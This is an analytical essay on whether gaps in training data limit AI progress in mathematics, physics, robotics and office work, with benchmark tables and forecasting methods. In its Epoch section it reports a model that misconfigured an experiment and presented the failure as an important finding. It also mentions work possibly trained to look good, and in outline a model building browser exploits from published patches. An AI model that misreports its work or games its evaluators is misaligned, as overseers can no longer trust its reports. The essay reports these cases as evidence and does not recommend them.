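Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. One proof, by Stepanov, uses the fact that a polynomial can have the same root several times, as (t − 2)³ does. It is hard to find anything similar for whole numbers. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas, one of them very new, in a simplified setting, and then identified the corresponding setting for the full problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To imitate repeated roots, Claude proposed a long chain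 of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. When the problem involves numbers up to X, the chain has √X links, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

So the model supplied much of the proof, working in a direction that a person had given it. Some of the inspiration was also recent. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result OpenAI announced on 6 October, six weeks before the work was finished.

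Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. No one could check that by hand in a few days, but Alpöge also released it as millions of lines of Lean code, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it is correct. To verify a Lean proof like this one, people mainly need to check that the short formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis, and the computer checks the rest.

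A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution in about 2035. The result also weakens the common objection that AI companies try long lists of problems and report only the ones that turn out to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that for decades people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

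Famous problems show what a system can do at its best. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably AI agents do ordinary research calculations. It uses 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics, and an expert could solve most of them in about a day or less.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
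| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent made only one attempt at each problem in each condition, so small differences may be chance.

Although the answers were new, most of the problems could be solved by applying a known technique to a slightly different case. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. One adapts a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini and GLM, which had web search, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as GPT-4 had kept applying familiar rules after researchers altered them.

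Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from earlier papers, yet the agents did about as well without looking anything up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature. The coverage argument correctly predicts strong performance here.

Some of the answers may have been in the training data, because some specialists used AI tools to prepare their solutions and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak. However, several of Astra's answers were right but were first marked wrong because the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors. Astra can't have copied those answers from the specialists.

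### Old methods or new ideas

Defenders of the coverage argument have a good reply to these results. Mathematics meets both conditions that ARC Prize set out in December 2025, because the training data contains plenty of mathematical knowledge and a computer can check the answers. A new theorem may therefore be a new combination of well-covered parts. Mathematicians' accounts of the proofs strongly support this reply.

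| Result | What it builds on | What seems to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Erdős's grid and established number theory | Using number systems of ever higher dimension on this problem |
| Jacobian | Multiplication of simple polynomials | A way to cut that map down to three dimensions |
| Aaronson-Ambainis | Work by Lovett and Zhang, Reimer and others | Extending these ideas and fitting them together |
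| Riemann | Stepanov's argument and theta lifts | Ideas from the simplified setting, and the very long chain |

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the unit distance model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, believes the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. Shankar disagreed about originality, and wrote that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample, warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

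Tsimerman's warning exposes a weakness in the reply. Human proofs also build on earlier work, so someone can describe almost any theorem as a recombination once they know the proof. A forecaster needs a way to tell in advance which combinations a model cannot produce.

Timothy Gowers suggests one in Alon and colleagues. Imagine giving an expert just enough hints to rebuild the proof, and writing the hints as a string of *k* yes-or-no choices. If the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

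2^k + t

because someone without the hints might have to try every possible string. Suppose each hint is one of about 1,000 standard suggestions, which takes ten yes-or-no choices. Three hints make about a billion combinations, which a fast and patient system might search. Ten hints make about 10³⁰, far too many to try blindly. A system that finds a proof of the second kind must be good at judging which ideas are promising, even if every idea is already in its data.

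Gowers thought the disproof of the unit distance conjecture could be found with few hints. The first would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number systems of increasing dimension. He was relieved that the result was a disproof, since a proof would probably have required a major new idea. But he expected AI to soon solve many problems where its success would be harder to explain away.

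That forecast has held up well. Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post from late November, describes an OpenAI proof that the number of steps in the fastest way to multiply two large *n* by *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as n^(9/4). Finding a fast method shows only that the exponent can be that low, but OpenAI also proved that no method can achieve a lower one. A lucky search for an example can't explain that result, because it covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. Aaronson had not expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

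It is less clear whether these proofs contain new concepts. In May, Scientific American wrote that groundbreaking ideas were beyond current language models. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as writing that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the standard ones. This comment is the best evidence so far that a model invented an important mathematical object, but it is a first reaction from the night of the release, when people had understood almost none of the proofs.

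Gangloff's argument about new *types* of object could still hold even if Moshkovitz is right, because mathematicians already knew what a code was. People will have to read the new proofs to find out whether any of them contains something comparable to Galois's use of groups, and Aaronson thinks understanding them may take years.

### Which versions survive

The unit distance result alone shows that a model can solve a problem whose solution is missing from its training data, since the model had no solution to copy and no human guidance beyond the question. Defenders of the coverage argument can still claim that a model will never succeed where the *methods* are missing too. None of these results clearly refutes that, because all of them belong to fields with a large literature.

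The weaker claim that thin coverage slows AI down fits the evidence better. Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents calculate extremely well but haven't led any notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In May, Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, saw very little effect of AI on arithmetic and algebraic geometry, where few people work and progress often requires new theory, though he expected this to change soon. Each example is compatible with the claim, but neither shows that thin coverage is the cause. Another possible cause in physics is that researchers have to decide what to calculate, and a computer can't check that decision the way it checks a proof.

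The results are also little help in estimating how often models fail. Wood pointed out that a published success leaves out all the times when AI offered a wrong proof, and a forecaster needs to count both successes and failures to estimate the chance that a model will solve the next problem. The results don't settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds skills either, because outsiders don't know what the models practised on.

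People also posed all the famous problems described here, so the successes don't test the "invention gap" that ARC-AGI-4 is meant to measure. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked to suggest new physics problems dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting question when the first one proves too hard. Physicists rarely write down how they make such choices, and a finished paper usually presents only the question that worked.

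## Robots and office work that nobody recorded

A physicist's published paper leaves out most of the choices behind it, and other kinds of work often leave even less of a record. The Internet has many pictures of folded towels and finished spreadsheets, but hardly any data on the movements that folded the towels and few step-by-step records of how the spreadsheets were built. AI systems remain far weaker at household chores and many office jobs than at mathematics, so these two areas are currently the best evidence for coverage arguments.

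### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compared the data behind language models with the data available to robots. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that go into a large vision-language model (one that handles both). This is easy to check for text alone. A training set of 15 trillion tokens holds about 11 trillion words, and someone who reads 200 words a minute without ever stopping would need

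11,250,000,000,000 ÷ 200 ÷ 525,600 minutes per year ≈ 107,000 years

A robot has to learn from video combined with the motion commands that produced the movements, and the Internet doesn't contain that combination. Companies create it mainly by *teleoperation*. A person remotely controls a robot as it repeatedly does a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The largest such data set reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, made by many robots in under a year. At that rate, Goldberg noted, a set as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

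Goldberg, a professor at Berkeley, didn't mean this as a forecast. He expects large models trained on data to produce general-purpose robots eventually and disputes only how soon, so his claim is of the "later" kind. *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, a summary from his research institute, CITRIS, contrasts his argument with hopes for robot surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years.

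One of the two assumptions behind the figure of 100,000 years is that collection never speeds up. The total would pass 100,000 years of data in 17 years if it doubled every year, or reach it in five if it grew tenfold every year. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would record that much in one year.

The other assumption is that a robot needs as much data as a language model. The four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake for less than two years in total, yet handles cups and toys better than most robots. Evolution may have given the child a head start, but developers can give robots one too by starting with a vision-language model that already recognises objects such as towels. The gap therefore partly reflects how inefficiently present systems learn, and a better learning method could shrink it without more recorded data.

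### Simulation, video and robots at work

Developers can also train robots in simulation, where data is easy to produce. This has worked well for drones and for robot dogs that climb stairs or do backflips, but badly for robots that handle objects. This is because grip depends on tiny changes of shape and on friction from microscopic roughness, which are hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

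Nobody had published the motor commands for a robot's backflip, and walking and grasping started with a similar lack of data. Robots improved faster at walking, for which simulators could supply the missing data. This is decent evidence that the missing data matters, but grasping may also have lagged because the contact forces that make it hard to simulate also make it hard to do.

Video is plentiful by comparison. YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, including many clips of people cooking and folding laundry. Even if all of it were usable, it would cover only about a third of Goldberg's gap, and a flat image doesn't show exactly where the fingers are in three dimensions. Goldberg didn't expect researchers to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. LeCun was more hopeful about YouTube, but as a way to learn how the world behaves in general, which requires less precision than picking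 up a glass.

Goldberg prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. These figures imply about seven seconds per package, or roughly 500 packages an hour. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, a failure rate of roughly 1% or less.

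Ambi's data set is many times larger than the biggest teleoperation set, but nearly all of it shows one job, sorting packages, so it adds little coverage of other tasks. The data helped Ambi develop machines that stack packages, which Goldberg considers very different from sorting. The robot taxi company Waymo has built up its data the same way. Both companies combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, and both call on human operators when something goes wrong. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what more data could do by itself.

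### Whether robots lack data or better hands

Poor hardware could explain many of the same failures. Goldberg and Euchner (2026) discuss how physical work depends on friction and touch in their interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. A gripper with a poor sense of touch may fail no matter how much data its controller was trained on.

Teleoperation can show whether a robot fails at a task because of its hardware or because it lacks the skill. If a person can fold a towel using only the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough for folding towels. If skilled operators fail too, more recordings probably won't help. The companies that collect towel-folding data evidently have robots that can fold towels under human control, so the hardware is mostly not the problem for chores like this.

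Practice is also slower for a robot. A computer game restarts instantly, and a developer can run thousands of copies, but when a robot drops a glass, someone has to sweep it up. Reinforcement learning therefore takes much more time and labor in a kitchen than in mathematics, even when people agree on what counts as success.

A good test of coverage would give a robot the same chores in homes that appear in its training data and in homes that don't. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the robot's success depends on familiar surroundings, and failures in the familiar homes would need another explanation. A video of a robot tidying one new kitchen doesn't show the success rate in either group of homes.

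### Buying the missing steps of office work

A finished Excel model doesn't show how the analyst decided which figures to trust, noticed that a total looked wrong or asked a colleague about it. AI companies buy these missing steps in two forms. The first is demonstrations, in which experts record how they do a task. OpenAI has reportedly worked with former investment bankers under the name Project Mercury. According to Forethought, companies that supply training data, such as Scale AI, have moved from crowds of ordinary workers to credentialed experts.

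The second form is a practice environment for reinforcement learning, which contains a task, the files and software needed for it, and a way of scoring the result. The startup Mechanize builds these environments out of real software. In one common design, a model has to recreate an existing program, and a computer can check whether the copy behaves like the original. The model doesn't need a record of how the original programmers worked, because it can find its own way to write a program that passes the check.

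Recording office work could be fairly quick. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in the same job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI companies would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. The method would help robots less, because a screen recording captures most of what an office worker does to a file, while a head camera doesn't capture how hard a cook presses on a knife.

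Employers may refuse to take part, because their internal data often gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought reports that AI suppliers currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects some companies to agree to exclusive deals in which a model learns from a company's records and works only for that company, which would supply the missing data one employer at a time.

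### One skill at a time, or general skill

In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the money going into these environments was a sign of weakness in AI systems. Human employees are useful, he said, because they can learn a new task on the job without a special training programme for each part of it. If AI systems could do that, companies wouldn't need to train them in advance to use a browser or build a spreadsheet. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the related argument that developers can train a model directly on a task with a checkable result, but for other tasks they have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over.

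Mechanize and others expect practice in enough different environments to produce general skill. They compare this to GPT-3, which could do tasks from a few examples after training on enough varied text. Early language systems also needed separate training for each task, so the fact that AI systems need it now doesn't show that they always will.

The evidence so far is mixed. In September 2026, Forethought judged that what models learn from reinforcement learning still transfers to other tasks only to a fairly limited extent, which fits Patel's view, but GPT-6 Astra's success at text games with hidden rules fits the opposing view.

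Tests on another game, *Slay the Spire*, give some evidence on both sides (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Models play this strategy game by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. People have written about the game for nearly a decade, so the researchers also tried its sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier (top human players win about 95% of games there and 85% at the original's), so these results don't show that Astra plays the newer game better, but its skill clearly didn't come only from reading about the old one.

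Even if Patel is right, training skills one at a time might be affordable. If the economy had 1,000 occupations with 20 distinct tasks each, and a good training environment for each task cost $100,000, all 20,000 environments would cost $2 billion, which a large AI company could pay. These numbers are made up. The real difficulty may be that firms do the "same" task differently. If each of 10,000 firms needed its own version of a single task, that task alone would cost $1 billion, and a system that learned on the job would be far more practical.

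### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them. Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the original professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

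*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test that October, when the best agent scored 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports how newer models did by mid-2026.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
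| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The difference between 6 projects and 38 is too large to be chance, but better models may not account for all of it. The last three agents also had a better harness, which let them operate more than 30 professional programs on a virtual desktop, work for up to 24 hours and revise their work after a second agent had criticised it. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other two had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The older scores came from earlier set-ups, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

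One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. One would expect this result if the system had learned from a great many pictures of bathrooms and very few records of people modelling one, but also if its training had rewarded work that looked good.

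The share of projects that the agents completed stayed level or rose slightly as the time a human professional took increased. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game. Training-data coverage may explain the success with code. The failures could also come from poor audio processing and slow reactions, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that training on recordings of people transcribing music would be enough for models to learn the task.

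### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

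A human employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise or redo every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

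Two weeks after that summary appeared, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although these two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Epoch has seen some progress. In an earlier attempt by its researcher Anson Ho, AI failed every task, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. For the 2026 test, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

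### Tasks that a computer can't score

The models did better on Epoch's clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This suggests that models may struggle with office work mainly because there is no reliable way to score it, and less because nobody recorded the steps.

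The Center for AI Safety learned how hard such scoring is when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened each piece of work in the relevant software and decided whether a client would accept it. Its developers adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four older agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, but it then accepted far too much work from newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
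|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But a developer who used it for reinforcement learning would reward many projects that a client would reject. To notice GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the room, which requires some of the same skills that the agents lack.

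Comparing different kinds of task helps separate the two explanations. The ARC-AGI-3 games had a clear score and almost no published record of how to play them, and scores stayed low for less than six months. Graphic design, by contrast, has plenty of finished examples, but no program can reliably tell whether a chart is clear. Fable 5.1's chart was unclear even though Epoch had supplied examples of its own. This comparison can't settle the question, and OpenAI may have trained on similar games. The two cases do suggest that a good way of scoring can often make up for missing records, and that adding finished examples isn't always enough when a task has no reliable score.

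It is less clear that the gap between verifiable tasks and other work is growing. On verifiable tasks, AI has advanced from school competitions to famous open problems. The automation rate for freelance work, where people judge the results, rose about sixfold in under a year. There is no common scale for comparing the two gains.

### Memory, computer skills and cost

Office work also depends on information that exists only inside one organisation. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a June 2026 test in which models had to piece together projects lasting several weeks from thousands of messages, emails, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. No general training set could have contained the facts of these projects, so results depended on how well a model could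 find them, remember them and notice which were out of date.

Results in software are similar, even though training data covers programming well and code is easy to check. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code licensed from companies. The best agent, using Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The test had only ten tasks and no matching set of public ones, so it can't show how much unfamiliar code lowered the score. Some of the tasks would be hard in any codebase, since they involve changing tax calculations or moving customers to a new system.

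Difficulty using ordinary software is becoming a weaker explanation for these failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Astra's mistake with the length limit in Epoch's experiment was unrelated to operating a computer.

Cost explains slow adoption better than it explains failed tests. The Center for AI Safety chose budgets that few projects would exhaust, so more money probably wouldn't have rescued most of them. But if every attempt by Fable 5 used its full $150, each acceptable project would cost

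$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

compared with a median of $200 for a human freelancer. That is an upper limit, but it leaves out the cost of paying someone to find the acceptable ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also observe that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of Fable 5.2.

### How fast the gaps are closing

For freelance work, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months, from about 0.026 to 0.19. If they rose by the same factor over the next eight, the automation rate would reach about 58% in early 2027. Forecasters should treat 58% as one possibility rather than the expected result, because it is extrapolated from two points and part of the rise came from a better harness, which developers can't improve by the same amount every time.

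A sudden rise is still plausible, because a client usually needs every part of a project to be right. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

A fairly small improvement in each part can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Epoch's score of 65% of requirements is well below this range, and the hardest requirements may be the last that systems learn to meet. Requirements in real projects also aren't independent, since one bad decision early on can cause many of them to fail.

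AI may improve at simulated office work sooner than at real office work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%. The same model fell short of Epoch's standard in November. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) had warned that even tests built from real jobs, including the Remote Labor Index, use tasks that are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do the whole job. Freelancers are given the goal and the files, whereas many employees have to work out what needs doing and whom to ask.

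Goldberg's figures measure how fast robot data is accumulating, not how fast robots' skills are improving. Teleoperation had produced about one year of varied data in a year, and Ambi averaged five and a half years of sorting data annually. Neither rate would close a gap of 100,000 years within a lifetime, so anyone forecasting household robots within a few years has to assume much faster collection, better simulation or a system that learns from far less data.

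## Weighing coverage against scaling trends

Forecasting when household robots will be useful requires more than a count of missing robot data. A forecaster can extend a trend in what AI systems have done so far, or work out what a task requires and when developers will have it. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares these two methods for AI in general.

### Two ways to forecast

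Erdil considers requirements such as the training data available in each field, the resources needed to score attempts at a task, and the computing power and experience a human brain needs to learn it. A coverage argument is a partial version of this method, since it is based only on the data.

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, but that reasoning from requirements is much better for tasks AI can't do at all or does very badly. People who only extrapolate tend to picture future AI as present AI with fewer mistakes. For example, an influential 2013 economics paper assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, and deep learning soon proved it wrong. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of important AI abilities that omitted question answering,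 programming and mathematics.

Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu took about 20% of US work, measured by wages, to be exposed to language models, and assumed that automation would pay for itself in 23% of that. This comes to 4.6% of all work. If automation cuts the cost of that work by 15%, its productivity rises by about 17.6%, and

0.046 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%

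is the gain for the whole economy over ten years (Acemoglu's own figure was 0.7%). Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but it leaves out everything that AI will learn to do in the meantime.

Reasoning from requirements can also produce a date, though a shaky one. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a person has used about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs had passed that total by 2023, and for most tasks developers can also supply as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that the number of operations needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in between. If the developers' total grows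 a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, which gives a chance of up to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets 10% for human-level AI by 2030, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Nearly all of this depends on the upper limit. If evolution's search could have succeeded with 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation gives between 33% and 60%. The method is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks. Erdil expected AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms, and named scientific reasoning as an example. An earlier study had treated the need for scientific skill as a reason to think language models would be less able to automate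 a task.

Erdil's prediction looked good by late 2026, but its success only partly supports the coverage argument. AI had proved several famous conjectures and did most research calculations in theoretical physics correctly, while robots still struggled with household chores. However, reasoning models had already made a large jump in mathematics by March 2025, so the prediction was less bold than it seems. Erdil's stated reason for choosing science also had less to do with data than with people, who probably have very efficient built-in methods for seeing and moving but not for doing science.

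### Predicting strength from rich data

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar forecast in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. He expected the language models of 2030 to be better than people at programming, hacking and mathematics, but much less advanced at physical work. He saw no reason to expect machines and people to be good at the same things, because they learn from very different data. Developers could also train models on data that no person can read, such as molecular structures, network traffic and astronomical images. A model might then understand stars and genes much better than people do and still struggle with basic physical tasks. Data from the physical world costs far more to collect than digital data, and Steinhardt gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari by 2030.

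Steinhardt's forecast for mathematics included a test in which the 2030 model and the mathematics professors at a particular university would try to prove five random theorems from a combinatorics journal. He gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more of them than the median professor, and prove them faster. Nobody seems to have run this test, but a system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis would very likely beat the median professor.

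The hacking forecast is also well on its way to coming true. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It analysed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Steinhardt had given a still-useful reason to expect such skill: a model can practise on open-source programs and check for itself whether an attack works, so it can produce much of its own training data.

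Steinhardt expected that in AI research, the 2030 model would run experiments and write them up, while people would choose the direction and judge the results. The division of labour in 2026 is close to this. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

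These forecasts correctly identified which skills would come early, but the skills arrived sooner than predicted. Steinhardt looked at how fast benchmark scores were rising and used the training data to judge where the rise would continue, so the successes came from combining coverage with trends.

### How well trends have predicted progress

Two years before that forecast, Steinhardt's research group had run a contest to forecast scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it, and at least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless as a test because it was too far beyond what AI could do. The forecasters, who typically use trends along with other methods, expected progress to accelerate steadily.

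| Date | Forecast from 2021 | Best MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8%, already reached by January |

The last score is the result of a Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score as high as 52%.

The prizes were small, so perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected team about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the June 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast. On the other benchmarks, models beat the forecast for academic knowledge (67.5% against 57.1%) and slightly beat it for video recognition. They fell short of the forecast (66.6% against 70.4%) for recognising pictures subtly altered to fool them. Pictures of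 the objects in that test were plentiful, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the slower progress.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year were much better. The 2023 MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of the predicted range, and the score for academic knowledge at the 66th. These results fit Erdil's argument, though two are too few to establish a method. By then models were solving half the MATH problems, and forecasters could list likely improvements, such as larger models and better training on written reasoning, and estimate how much each would add.

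METR follows a longer trend, in the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, a model would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

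METR (2026) found in a January revision that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since GPT-2, the same rate as in its original study. The rate has varied over shorter periods. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that progress in 2025 would be even faster, with a horizon of eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes. In that case, the trend predicted progress better than reasoning about what new methods should make possible.

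It is also hard to know which part of a trend to extend. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing costs. A five-hour horizon would grow to about 66 hours in two years if it doubled every 196 days, and to 500 hours if it grew tenfold a year.

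By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, though the trend could continue past that point. The set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached about 168 in November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, roughly five months ahead of the trend. Mantell and Stewart point out that this is "just one data point", so it is too early to conclude that the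 trend has steepened.

The change in September 2024 mattered much more. The best model in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. Adding 6 points a year would have given about 144 for November 2026, a miss of 30 points. Progress accelerated because developers had found a new source of training in reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. This could not have been seen in the earlier scores, but someone who had asked which tasks could supply their own training signal might have predicted faster progress in mathematics and programming.

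### Scores near zero

An extrapolation needs a level and a slope, and a score near zero provides neither. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model gets none right. Its real chance of answering a typical question might be 3%, 0.1% or one in a million, and the score could be zero in each case. (At 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time.)

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the odds of success grow tenfold every year.

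| Real success rate today | Time until the model gets half the questions right |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 years |
| 0.1% | 3 years |
| One in a million | 6 years |

The forecaster can't tell these cases apart and doesn't know the growth rate either. Two scores of zero in a row are equally compatible with no improvement and with a thousandfold improvement in the success rate, from one in a million to one in a thousand.

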